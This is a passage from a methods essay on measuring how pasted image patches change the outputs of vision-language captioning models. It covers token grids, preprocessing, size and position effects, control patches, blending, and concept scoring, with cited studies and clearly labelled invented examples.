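columns of squares, where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch 34 pixels wide touches three columns if it starts within 8 pixels of a grid line and four if it starts further along. The same goes for rows, so moving the small dog by a few pixels can raise its count from 9 tokens to 16. At most four of these squares contain only dog. The others mix the dog with the floor around it.

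A study should report patch size as a share of the image's area, as a width in pixels, and as a number of image tokens. The share of the area allows patches to be compared across photographs of different sizes. The width in pixels, measured after the model has resized the image, limits how much detail the patch can show. The number of image tokens shows how much of a particular model's input comes directly from the patch.

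### What preprocessing does to a patch

CLIP-style image encoders often crop their input. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which shrinks the picture until its shorter side is, say, 224 pixels, then keeps only the central square. A 640 by 480 photograph becomes 299 by 224, and the crop removes about 37 pixels from both the left and the right, equivalent to 80 pixels on each side of the original. A dog 64 pixels wide, pasted against the left edge, would be cropped out before the image reached the encoder, and the experimenter would record a caption that failed to mention it. Chew and colleagues took the sensible precaution of checking each photograph after cropping to make sure the objects were still visible.

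Commercial models mostly shrink pictures instead. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, each image token in Claude covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the model shrinks any picture that exceeds its limits. Older Claude models allow 1,568 tokens and a longest side of 1,568 pixels, while Claude 4.7 and later models allow 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels. OpenAI has similar rules based on 32-by-32-pixel squares, but its limits also depend on the developer's "detail" setting.

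Suppose a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels contains a pasted dog 200 pixels wide and high. The table shows how these rules affect it. The last column assumes that the models process images in the same squares that the companies count by.

| Model and setting | Photograph after resizing (pixels) | Width of the dog (pixels) | Squares the dog touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, before 4.7 | 1,269 × 952 | 127 | 25 to 36 |
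| Claude, 4.7 and later | 2,000 × 1,500 | 200 | 64 to 81 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 384 | 51 | 4 to 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 1,830 × 1,370 | 183 | 36 to 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 2,000 × 1,500 | 200 | 49 to 64 |

The dog covers 1.3 percent of the picture in every row, but a newer Claude model receives more than twice as many tokens for each dog as an older one. An experimenter comparing the two might mistake the effect of the extra tokens for a better ability to detect dogs.

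The easiest protection is to resize the background image before pasting anything into it, so that the company's software doesn't need to resize the composite. If the software shrinks the composite, it also blends the patch's edge with the background and moves the patch relative to the grid. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an option that developers can set to have Claude reject oversized images instead of shrinking them. According to the guide, Claude also pads the bottom and right of an image with blank pixels until each side is a multiple of 28, so a patch in the bottom right corner may share its tokens with empty space.

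A background image of 896 by 896 pixels avoids most of this. Because 896 is a multiple of 28, 32 and 56, the image fits the grids of Claude, GPT-6 Astra, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 exactly. It is also small enough that none of these models shrinks it, as long as GPT-6 Astra isn't set to low detail. Smaller photographs have to be enlarged first, which adds tokens but no detail.

Anthropic warns that lossy formats such as JPEG can introduce artefacts, especially after several rounds of compression. If the experimenter opens a JPEG, pastes in a dog and saves the result as a JPEG again, pixels far from the dog also change slightly, so the dog is no longer the only difference from the original. Saving both pictures in a lossless format such as PNG prevents this.

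Some models divide a large picture into tiles and process each tile separately. OpenAI counts tokens this way for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with a fixed number for every picture and a further number for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels. These models would shrink the photograph in the example to 1,024 by 768 pixels, which takes two tiles across and two down. If the tiles start from the top left corner, the boundary between the left and right tiles cuts a dog in the centre in half. The fixed number probably covers a small copy of the whole photograph, because a picture sent at low detail uses only that number of tokens. In that case the model receives the dog three times, once whole and small and twice as half a dog. A tiled model could therefore name a central patch less often than one slightly to the left because of the tile boundary, rather than any general effect of central position.

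### Separating size from detail

A small object in a photograph tends to have fewer pixels, so its details are blurred. It is also more likely to have other objects around it, and it may be near the edge. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied these properties one at a time. Their models date from 2023 and answered questions instead of writing free captions, so the numbers don't apply to current captioning models, but the method does.

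They began with seven models and two sets of questions about photographs, one about objects and one about printed text. They sorted the questions into five equal groups by the size of the object or text in question. BLIP-2's accuracy varied most, by 16.7 points between groups for objects and 21.8 points for text. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best model, had gaps of 7.3 and 9.1 points. But this didn't show that size was the cause. In the photographs with text, the smallest targets also had more text around them, with an average of 14.9 other pieces compared with 7.6 for the largest.

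For the controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues put three-, five- or seven-digit numbers on a plain white background and asked five openly available models to read them. The score measured how closely the answer matched the number.

To vary detail while keeping size fixed, the researchers shrank a picture of the number and then enlarged it to its original size, which blurred it. Scores rose steeply as the height of the digits before enlargement increased from 4 to 8 pixels, then levelled off. The threshold was the same for all five models, regardless of the number's length, and was close to the point at which the researchers themselves could read the digits.

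To vary size while keeping detail fixed, Zhang and colleagues enlarged 8-pixel-high digits by up to 5.5 times. Most models read the larger digits better, and the gain was greater for longer numbers. Size made little difference to LLaVA-1.5 and hardly any to Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained extensively on reading text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger objects help because they occupy more tokens and because training captions mostly describe large objects. The second explanation would apply directly to captioning, since a model trained on captions that omit small objects may learn to omit them too.

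A patch experiment can use this method. Shrinking a dog patch from 200 pixels to 50 reduces both its detail and its number of tokens, and either could explain why the captioner stops mentioning the dog. So the experimenter also makes a third patch, shrunk to 50 pixels and then enlarged to 200. If the captions mention this blurred dog about as often as the sharp 200-pixel one, 50 pixels provide enough detail to recognise it, and the small dog must be missing from captions because of its size.

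Zhang and colleagues also added between one and nine other numbers and asked the models to read a particular one. Every model did worse as the count rose, though Qwen-VL-Chat read digits 12 pixels high perfectly at every count. With digits 8 pixels high, it lost 10 points. A crowded photograph may therefore need a larger patch than an empty one to produce the same mention effect, which is a reason to use the same photographs at every patch size.

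Zhang and colleagues' most surprising result was that nearly all the models read a number better when a grid line cut through it. They slid the number sideways across the picture in small steps, so that it sometimes lay inside one square of the grid and sometimes straddled two. The exception was Fuyu-8B, whose squares are 30 pixels wide. Even Qwen-VL-Chat, which was close to perfect, varied by about 10 points. The models probably read the number better on a grid line because it gets two tokens there instead of one. When they slid the number downwards, only LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern. A horizontal line cuts through every digit at once, and the two halves end up far apart in the sequence of tokens, which runs row by row.

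The effect concerns objects about the size of one token, so a dog 200 pixels wide should hardly be affected. But moving a small patch by a few pixels could change the result. An experimenter can shift each patch by a random distance of up to one token in both directions and average the results.

### Object size and image size in CIVET

Newer models differ in the minimum patch size they need. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed single objects on a plain background in each cell of a 9 by 9 grid and asked models from 2024 to choose an answer from a list. Most objects were simple shapes, such as a yellow star, but three were a giraffe, an elephant and a zebra cut out of COCO photographs. That part of the study is close to a patch insertion experiment with a blank background image.

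The researchers varied the size of the whole image and used two object sizes, the smaller half the width and height of the regular one. The table shows how often each model chose the right animal, where guessing would give 33 percent. The figures for small animals are the figures for regular ones minus the published differences.

| Model | 336-pixel image, regular / small (%) | 672-pixel image, regular / small (%) | 1,344-pixel image, regular / small (%) |
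|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55 / 40 | 91 / 41 | 91 / 44 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 56 / 30 | 90 / 62 | 80 / 65 |
| Molmo 7B-O | 34 / 33 | 69 / 35 | 70 / 33 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 60 / 28 | 86 / 58 | 97 / 88 |
| CLIP | 65 / 49 | 67 / 58 | 67 / 56 |

In the row for Qwen2-VL, accuracy follows the animal's width in pixels, and so its number of tokens, even though a small animal fills only a quarter as much of the picture as a regular one. A small animal in a 672-pixel image is as wide in pixels as a regular one in a 336-pixel image, and the model gets 58 and 60 percent right. A small animal in a 1,344-pixel image is as wide as a regular one in a 672-pixel image, and the results are 88 and 86 percent. Qwen2-VL processes pictures at their original size, so enlarging a picture gives it more tokens for everything in it.

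LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo use CLIP's encoder, which accepts only pictures 336 pixels wide, so they have to shrink a larger picture or divide it into tiles. Increasing the image width from 672 to 1,344 pixels barely improved their results. At larger image sizes, the share of the picture that a patch covers predicts these models' results better than the patch's size in pixels, so a study that reported only pixels would be misleading.

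The size of the effect also depended on the object. Halving the width of the simple shapes lowered the models' accuracy at naming them by at most 9 points at any image size, compared with as much as 50 points for the animals. One possible reason is that a star is recognisable from its outline, while an elephant may not be.

The study used one cut-out per animal, so we can't know whether a result applies to elephants in general or only to the elephant pictured. Molmo, for instance, did very well with the giraffe and very badly with the elephant at the largest image size. Rizzoli and colleagues tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, and they point out that two object sizes aren't enough to describe the effect of size.

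### Position

The evidence that models generally favour the centre of an image is weaker than one might expect. Such a preference would be plausible, because most photographers put their subject in the middle and a model could learn to give less weight to the edges.

The evidence for controlling patch position comes mainly from models like CLIP that match pictures with texts. Chew and colleagues used 418 photographs that each show a piece of furniture with a smaller object on it, beside it or under it. They had 17 models choose which of four descriptions fitted, counting only the one that named both objects as right. Every model did worse when the smaller object was off to the side. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 76.7 percent for one standard version of CLIP, and from 65.7 to 10.5 percent for a smaller model trained on public data.

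In a second test, Chew and colleagues placed a single object on a textured background, either in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid or in the outer ring. The object was one, three or five of the encoder's squares wide. Accuracy was higher in the centre at every size. At the smallest size, for which they give exact figures, the gap averaged only 3.5 points across four models (25.5 percent in the centre and 22.1 outside), compared with 36 points for the same models on the photographs. Accuracy was low throughout the second test, which leaves less room for a difference. Even so, being off-centre seems to reduce accuracy mainly when something else is in the middle. This is usually the case for an inserted patch, because the photograph's own subject tends to be in the centre.

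This may not carry over to captioners. Chew and colleagues traced the problem to the step where CLIP condenses the whole picture into a single vector. The vectors for individual squares still contained information about the object at the side. Most vision-language models pass those individual vectors to the language model, so the information should at least reach it. Models that use a single vector don't always favour the centre either. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) split pictures into seven segments and found that Long-CLIP favoured the first and last positions over the middle.

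*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of complete vision-language models. Zhu, Bai and colleagues arranged nine pictures from the web in a 3 by 3 grid, gave the model a caption, and asked whether any of the pictures matched it. They repeated the question with the matching picture in each of the nine positions, for 10,000 captions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

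| Model | Worst position (%) | Centre (%) | Best position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 86.8 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 81.8 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.0 | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 81.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68.0 | 71.8 | 76.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 65.9 | 65.9 | 77.8 |

The centre was the best position for Gemma 3n and the worst for InternVL3. The newest model, Qwen3-VL, was more sensitive to position than its predecessor of similar size. With 10,000 captions for each position, a gap of 8 points is far too large to be due to chance.

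Each picture in this test filled a ninth of the image, much more than most patches do, so smaller pictures could show bigger differences. The matching picture was always present, so the right answer was always "yes" and a model that tends to answer "yes" scores well. This affects comparisons between models more than between positions, because the question stayed the same while the picture moved.

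Zhu and colleagues think the bias arises in the language model. They pasted single pictures onto white backgrounds and found that the encoder's output matched the caption about equally well wherever the picture was placed. But in the language model, each image token can draw only on the tokens before it, so early tokens have less context than later ones. If they are right, two captioners with the same encoder can be weak at different positions.

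The results of Rizzoli and colleagues fit this, but they also show that where a model does worst depends on the question. LLaVA-NeXT 13B recognised shapes worst in the top corners (83 and 90 percent) and almost perfectly in the lower part of the picture. But when it had to say whether an object was matte or glossy, it did best near the centre (up to 81 percent) and worst towards the corners (down to 45). So an experimenter can't use the position effect measured with one concept to correct the results for others.

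Models are also poor at saying where something is. The four vision-language models placed the animals in the correct ninth of the picture only 37 to 53 percent of the time. A caption that puts the pasted dog on the wrong side of the room therefore still counts as mentioning the dog. No published study seems to have mapped position effects in the free captions of a 2026 model, so each experiment has to measure these effects itself.

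### Crossing size with position

A grid is the simplest design that can separate the effects of patch size and position. On a background image of 896 by 896 pixels, the patch could be 32, 64, 128 or 256 pixels wide. On Qwen3-VL these patches have the area of 1, 4, 16 and 64 image tokens and cover about 0.13, 0.5, 2 and 8 percent of the picture. Doubling the width covers a wide range in few steps. Dividing the picture into 3 by 3 equal cells gives nine positions, and the largest patch fits inside a cell with 42 pixels to spare, enough for a random shift of up to one token.

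Four patch sizes and nine positions make 36 combinations. With ten pictures of a dog to insert into 90 photographs, there are 900 pairs, and testing every pair in every combination would take 32,400 captions for this one concept. The experimenter can instead assign each pair to one combination at random, with 25 pairs in each, which takes only 900 captions, plus one for each untouched photograph.

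Twenty-five captions give only a rough estimate of the mention rate for any single combination of size and position. If the true rate is 50 percent, the standard error is 10 points. Each size appears in 225 captions, spread evenly over the positions, which lowers the standard error to about 3 points. Each position appears in 100 captions. All these errors are somewhat larger in practice because trials share dogs and photographs. MetaIC's composites don't allow the effects of size and position to be separated, because the size of each inserted object depended on the background.

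Everything else either stays fixed, like the instruction and the length limit, or varies at random, like the shift of the patch within its cell.

Overlap with the main object needs a record of its own, because the design can't keep it constant. A patch 256 pixels wide in the centre will usually hide part of the subject, while one 32 pixels wide in a corner will hide nothing. With COCO photographs, a program can calculate it as MetaIC did, as the share of the main object's box that the patch covers. A logistic regression can then estimate the effects together:

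log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log₂(w) + c · v + position

Here p is the probability that the caption mentions the dog, w is the patch's width, v is the overlap, and the last term takes a separate value for each of the nine cells. The coefficient b shows how much the odds of a mention rise each time the width doubles. The same model, fitted to mentions of the main object instead of the dog, describes displacement. Control patches are needed to determine whether the patch displaced the main object by hiding it or by drawing the caption elsewhere.

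The formula also assumes that patch size has the same effect in every position. That may be wrong, for example if small patches fail only near the edges. There are enough data for a crude check, which compares the two smaller sizes with the two larger ones, separately for the centre and the outer cells.

### Why one size can give the wrong ranking

The main result of such an experiment is a curve for each concept that shows the mention effect at each patch size. Studies often report the effect at only one size, which can make comparisons between concepts misleading. The table gives invented results for two concepts in photographs that contain neither, so the mention rate without a patch is zero.

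| Width of the patch (pixels) | Share of the area (%) | Captions naming a stop sign (%) | Captions naming a bicycle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.13 | 30 | 5 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 55 | 35 |
| 128 | 2 | 65 | 75 |
| 256 | 8 | 70 | 95 |

A stop sign is a red octagon, which a few tokens can convey, but captioners may treat it as part of the street and leave it out even when it is large. A bicycle's thin tubes disappear when the picture shrinks, but a large bicycle is hard to ignore. The curves for the two concepts cross at a patch width of about 100 pixels, or 1.3 percent of the image area. Two experimenters could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree, because the stop sign would be 20 points ahead with 64-pixel patches and the bicycle would be 25 points ahead with 256-pixel patches.

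Averaging the mention rate over patch sizes makes the stop sign (55 percent) and the bicycle (52.5 percent) look about equally strong, and the averages depend on which sizes the experimenter tests. Two numbers describe each curve better. The first is the width at which half of the captions mention the concept. Drawing straight lines between the points, with each doubling of the width as an equal step, gives about 56 pixels for the stop sign and 83 for the bicycle. The second is the mention rate at the largest size, though many concepts may be close to 100 percent there, and differences between them will be mostly noise.

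Two models' accuracy curves can cross in practice. Rizzoli and colleagues found that the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model named regular-sized animals in the largest images more accurately than the bigger one (91 versus 80 percent). When the animals were half as wide, the bigger model was more accurate (65 versus 44 percent).

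## Control patches that separate the concept from the paste

In the invented example of 200 photographs, pasting in a dog lowered the number of captions that named the main object from 190 to 150. Some of those 40 captions might have dropped the main object even if the experimenter had pasted in a blank square, because pasting a dog does several things at once:

- It hides part of the photograph.
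- It adds hard edges, along with colours and textures from another picture.
- It adds a recognisable object, which competes for space in a short caption.
- It adds a dog in particular.

A control patch does some of these things without showing a dog. It goes into the same photographs at the same size and position. No control is perfect, so it helps to use several.

| Control patch | What it shares with the dog patch | What can go wrong |
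|---|---|---|
| Plain grey square | Hides the same area, hard edges | The caption may describe it as "a grey box" |
| Blur over the same area of the photograph | Hides the detail there | Rough shapes and colours remain visible, and there is no hard edge |
| Scrambled copy of the dog patch | Hides the same area, hard edges, same colours and textures | Adds edges between the tiles, and parts of the dog may still be recognisable |
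| Unrelated object | Everything except the dog | The object has associations of its own |
| Piece of the same photograph | Hides the same area, hard edges | It may repeat the main object |

If the concept patch is a cut-out of a dog, a grey control with the same outline is a silhouette of a dog, and a captioner may well name it. The experimenter can use rectangular patches throughout, or give the grey control the outline of another object with a similar area, though that control hides slightly different pixels than the dog cut-out does.

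### How models respond to a blank area

Covering part of an image with a plain square can affect a model's output by adding a pattern as well as by hiding content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out random squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. When half of the image was covered, the classifier's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. The paper calls this kind of distortion *missingness bias*.

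Filling with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over, so blur doesn't fully hide what is underneath.

The bias can also affect answers about other objects. Jain and colleagues trained networks to list the objects in COCO photographs, then hid the people in 21,634 of them. Hiding the people often changed which other objects the ResNet listed. This happened less with a vision transformer, the design behind most current captioners' encoders. For the transformer, they left out the vectors for the hidden squares before the first attention layer instead of painting over the area. Blacked-out pixels also affected vision transformers less than the ResNet, though more than missing vectors did. With an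 open captioner and a patch aligned to the grid, leaving out vectors could measure the effect of hiding alone, since it adds nothing for the caption to describe.

Transformers can also have this bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that correctly answered "tumor" for a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on the share of the image removed, which is reassuring for a patch that covers a few percent. They also write that nobody knows how the bias varies with the model's design and the variety of its data.

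Their measure, which comes from Jain and colleagues, compares how often a classifier gives each answer on altered and on original images:

missingness bias = D_KL(answer frequencies on altered images ‖ answer frequencies on original images)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when two sets of frequencies are the same and grows as they differ more. A captioning experiment can use it to compare how often each noun appears in the 200 captions with a grey square and the 200 without. If "sign", "box" or "screen" becomes much more common with the square, the captioner is describing the square itself, so the square is a poor substitute for simply hiding part of the image.

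There is little evidence on which fill is best for a vision-language model. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) hid regions of COCO photographs from LLaVA-1.5 as part of a method for detecting hallucinated objects. The method scored 87.97 out of 100 with grey, 87.31 with an average colour and 87.23 with black. These small differences suggest that the colour hardly matters on average for that task, but individual captions can still depend on it.

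### Captions of partly hidden photographs

Du, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Resilience*, tested this on free-form captions from four models: LLaVA, GIT, BLIP and ViT-GPT2. They took 60 images, ten from each of six collections that ranged from COCO photographs to Pokémon drawings, and covered random parts with black, white or grey squares. The squares were 4 to 256 pixels wide, and the share of the image they covered rose in steps of 5 percent. The researchers then used sentence embeddings to measure how similar each new caption was to the original.

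The captions stayed close to the originals when the squares covered little of the image, and even at high coverage when the important parts remained visible. Similarity fell nonlinearly as coverage rose. Large squares changed the captions more because they were more likely to cover something important, and they could produce a wrong caption even at low coverage. The colour of the squares also led LLaVA to mention things that weren't in the image.

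Sometimes the caption of a masked image included details that the original caption had left out. Du and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of masking, though they note that some of the details were wrong. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation, but the paper doesn't report captioning the untouched images a second time, which would help measure that noise. It also plots results only for LLaVA, so it provides better evidence that captions can survive masking than evidence of how often they do.

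In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) compared nine models, from a 2017 captioner to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on 100 COCO photographs and 100 film stills. They covered about a third of each image with a black, soft-edged window in one of three positions, and collected captions from the models and people.

One example shows people fleeing a fire in a town. The 2017 captioner described the original still as people sitting in front of a building. For all three masked versions it described an indoor scene, once "a dark room", which suggests that it was describing the black window. The 2023 version of Gemini still described the fire in two of the three. In the third it mentioned only a woman looking to the right and some blurred people, but the human caption also left out the fire, so the window had presumably covered it.

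Human captions of the same masked pictures are therefore a useful addition to an insertion experiment. If people also stop mentioning the bus when a grey square covers half of it, the square has removed information, but if only the model stops, it is reacting to the square itself. Murlidaran and Eckstein used this comparison and found that even recent models sometimes depend on different parts of an image than people do.

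The newer models' instruction probably helped them ignore the window. It asked for a one-sentence best guess at what was happening, without objects that don't help explain the scene. The same models might mention a large black area more often under a neutral instruction such as "describe this image".

*How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* gives some indirect evidence of how much a leftover hole can affect captions. The researchers either blacked out or blurred the centre of each photograph before a diffusion model repaired it. The choice made little difference with two older versions of Stable Diffusion. With Stable Diffusion 3, blacking out the centre reduced the captions' similarity to human-written ones much more than blurring it did: by 17.9 against 2.4 percent for BLIP, 24.6 against 3.0 for Qwen2.5-VL, and 29.5 against 6.7 for LLaVA. The repaired pictures also differed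 about ten times as much from the originals when the centre had been blacked out. Stable Diffusion 3 probably often failed to fill the hole, so the captioners had to describe a photograph with a damaged centre.

### Scrambled copies

A scrambled copy keeps the dog patch's colours and textures but should no longer show a dog. The usual method is to cut the patch into square tiles and shuffle them. According to *When Semantics Regulate* (2025), shuffling breaks up the layout of the scene for CLIP but leaves local texture mostly intact.

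Scrambled objects are harder to recognize when the tiles are smaller. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) scrambled 2,000 photographs of everyday objects, each 224 pixels square, and had CLIP choose among 102 labels. CLIP was right on 89.7 percent of the intact photographs, 78.6 percent with 64-pixel tiles, 61.4 percent with 32-pixel tiles and 33.9 percent with 16-pixel tiles, which cut each picture into 196 pieces. Guessing would be right about 1 percent of the time. Even a small tile can contain a recognizable detail, such as a dog's fur or nose.

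Shuffling also adds new edges. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), a study of objects that look like faces, CLIP labelled scrambled regions as human at a high rate. To test whether the tile edges were responsible, the researchers added three more versions of each region: a blurred one, an intact one with a grid of lines drawn over it, and a phase-scrambled one. Phase scrambling treats the picture as a sum of waves and shifts each wave's position at random while keeping its strength. This produces a cloudy texture with the same colours and mix of coarse and fine detail, but no tiles or objects.

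The captions reveal whether a scrambled patch still shows the concept. In the example, 2 of the 200 captions of untouched photographs mention a dog. If 14 mention one after the scrambled patch is inserted, the scrambling has left enough of the dog to recognise, and the tiles should be smaller.

### Unrelated objects and pieces of the same photograph

The closest control for a pasted dog is a pasted unrelated object, such as an umbrella. Both cover part of the image, add hard edges and give the model something new to mention, so subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the effect of pasting itself. *Noise or Signal* (2020) applied this logic to ImageNet classifiers by comparing accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Both sets have the flaws of pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures how much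 the background's content matters. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the same pictures but pairs them individually, so that both images in a pair have the same object pixels at the same place and size. A patch experiment instead keeps the background and swaps the object.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses this kind of control with vision-language models. The models rated how concrete words are and how easily they call up a mental picture, with no image, a white image, noise, a photograph of something else or a photograph that matched the word. Photographs of something else generally made the ratings less accurate than no image or a white one, but didn't consistently raise or lower them, whereas matching photographs raised them.

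An umbrella may suggest rain or a beach, so the experimenter needs several unrelated objects, with several exemplars of each.

A piece cut from elsewhere in the same photograph hides the same area as the concept patch and also has hard edges, but its lighting and camera match the rest of the photograph. Comparing it with the scrambled patch helps show whether foreign colours and textures matter. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* used background crops from the same image as one of its controls. The piece shouldn't contain the main object, or the caption might change from "a bus" to "two buses". A piece of plain sky is not very different from a grey square.

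### Dividing the 20 points

Suppose the experimenter now captions each of the 200 photographs with three control patches as well as the dog. The numbers are again invented.

| Inserted patch | Captions naming the main object | Loss compared with no patch (points) | Extra loss compared with the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 0 | |
| Grey square | 180 | 5 | 5 |
| Scrambled dog | 176 | 7 | 2 |
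| Unrelated object | 165 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| Dog | 150 | 20 | 7.5 |

Hiding part of the photograph behind a hard-edged square lowers the score by 5 points. Foreign colours and textures lower it by another 2, and the presence of some recognisable object by another 5.5. The remaining 7.5 points are the concept-specific effect, which comes from the object being a dog. An experimenter who used only the grey square as a control would have subtracted 5 points from the total drop of 20 and attributed 15 to the dog, twice the concept-specific effect. The size of such an effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which control was subtracted.

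The control patches make much less difference to the mention effect. A grey square or an umbrella rarely makes a captioner write "dog", so nearly all of the 64 points should remain after subtraction.

Smaller steps need more photographs. Suppose that between the unrelated object and the dog, 30 captions lose the main object and 15 gain it. The formula for paired captions gives a standard error of

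√(45 − 15²/200) / 200 = 0.033

so the 7.5 points have a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 14. If 10 captions lose the main object and 6 gain it between the grey square and the scrambled dog, the 2-point step has an interval of about −2 to 6. With 200 photographs, the experimenter couldn't tell whether foreign texture has any effect at all. Reusing the same few dogs and umbrellas would widen both intervals further.

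### When the effects don't add

The split treats the total loss as a sum:

displacement = hiding + texture + object + concept

This assumes that each part removes the same number of mentions whatever else is in the picture. That can't be exactly right, because if the grey square has already removed a mention of the bus, the dog can't remove it again.

Alternatively, we can assume that each step removes a share of the remaining mentions. Pasting an unrelated object leaves 165 mentions and pasting a dog leaves 150, a further loss of 9.1 percent. Applied to the original mention rate of 95 percent, this would be 8.6 percentage points instead of 7.5. The two assumptions give similar answers here because most mentions survive every step. They would differ a lot if the main object disappeared from most captions.

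Dependence between the parts is a bigger problem. A captioner might still write "a bus" when a grey square covers half of the bus, or when a dog stands beside a fully visible bus, but write only "a dog in a street" when the dog covers half of the bus. Neither covering the bus nor adding the dog would cause the loss alone, but the split would attribute all of it to the dog. The experimenter can check for this by running all the controls twice, once with patches that cover part of the main object and once with patches that cover none of it. If the concept-specific effect is about 7 points both times, adding the parts is a reasonable approximation. If it is 3 points without overlap and 12 with it, the study should report both figures.

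The object step also depends on how well each object fits its scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that models recognise objects less well the further the object is in meaning from the scene. If the dogs fit the photographs better than the unrelated objects do, the captioner may recognise more of the dogs, and part of the 7.5 points will reflect that better fit. Choosing control objects that are about as likely as dogs to appear in those scenes reduces this problem.

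### Blending the edges

Blending smooths the join between patch and photograph, so it might seem to make some of the controls unnecessary. The simplest method blurs the edge. Poisson blending goes further and recalculates every pixel of the patch. *Deep Image Blending* (2019) gives the standard formula, which finds the new pixels f by minimising

∬ |∇f − v|² over the patch, with f equal to the photograph along the patch's border

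Here ∇f is the change in brightness from each pixel to its neighbours, and v is the same quantity in the original patch. The blended patch keeps its internal contrasts but takes its overall brightness and colour from the surroundings.

Poisson blending removes the hard edge but also changes the dog. If the patch's border is 100 units brighter than the floor everywhere, on a scale from 0 to 255, blending darkens the whole patch by 100 units, and a pale dog of brightness 200 becomes dark grey, at 100. With a tight cut-out, the border is the dog's own fur, so the dog takes on the colour of the floor and may be hard to spot. The same exemplar also looks different in every photograph. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016), a study of how to detect faked pictures, notes that the new colours can make the lighting irregular.

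Blending can also nearly erase a control patch. A grey square has no internal contrast, so Poisson blending replaces it with a smooth mixture of the surrounding colours. The experimenter would then be comparing a visible dog with a barely visible control.

Most evidence on whether edges matter comes from training object detectors on composites. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that detectors trained on directly pasted objects did badly on real pictures. Training on several copies of each composite, identical except for the blending, raised average precision, a standard score for detectors, by 8 points over no blending. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) also got its worst results from direct pasting and its best from mixing four methods, while three kinds of blur did about equally well. But *Augmentation for small object detection*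 (2019) gained nothing from blurring the edges of pasted objects. These detectors could learn that a hard edge marks an object. A captioner not trained on composites has had less chance to learn this, so edges may matter less to it.

Pasting leaves other signs even when the edges are perfect. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched light direction, shadows, colour tone, scale and perspective. Trained networks can adjust a patch's colours to its new surroundings, but this again changes the exemplar. An image generator can also make detectable changes outside the edited area. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), one detector identified partly regenerated photographs with 94 percent accuracy, which fell to 55 percent after the researchers removed the generator's traces from the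 rest of the image. Seven ways of blending the edges made little difference.

For the main experiment, it is probably better to leave hard edges on both the dog and the control patches, so that the subtraction removes their effect. The experimenter can then repeat some trials with blurred and Poisson-blended edges, as *Cut, Paste and Learn* did with its training pictures. If the dog's concept-specific effect is much smaller with blurred edges, part of that effect came from how the dog was pasted in. Poisson blending recolours the dog, so a smaller effect could also mean that the dog had become harder to recognise. To check this, the experimenter should caption the recoloured dog on its own.

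## Finding the concepts that change captions most

Subtracting the controls gives the experimenter a number for one concept. For example, a dog lowers mentions of the main object by 7.5 points more than an unrelated object does. To learn whether dogs change captions more than clocks or stop signs do, the experimenter needs the same number for every concept in the bank, measured in the same photographs with patches at the same sizes and positions. If the dogs went into crowded streets and the clocks into empty rooms, the ranking would partly reflect the difference between streets and rooms.

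A large bank of concepts also provides a good control. The experimenter can compare the dog with the average of all the other concepts instead of with an umbrella, which has associations of its own. Subtracting this average doesn't change the order of the concepts, and each score then measures how much a concept's effect differs from that of a typical pasted object.

### Averages and their spread

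A concept's score averages over everything that may vary without changing the concept:

score = (1/K) Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ (dₖᵢ − cᵢ)

Here K is the number of exemplars, and n is the number of trials per exemplar. Trial i is one photograph with one patch size and one position. For displacement, dₖᵢ is 1 if inserting exemplar k removed the main object from the caption, −1 if it added the object, and 0 otherwise. cᵢ is the same quantity for the control patch in the same place. The inner sum gives a score for each exemplar, and the outer sum weights all exemplars equally.

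The average alone can mislead. In the table, two invented concepts have the same score but very different exemplars.

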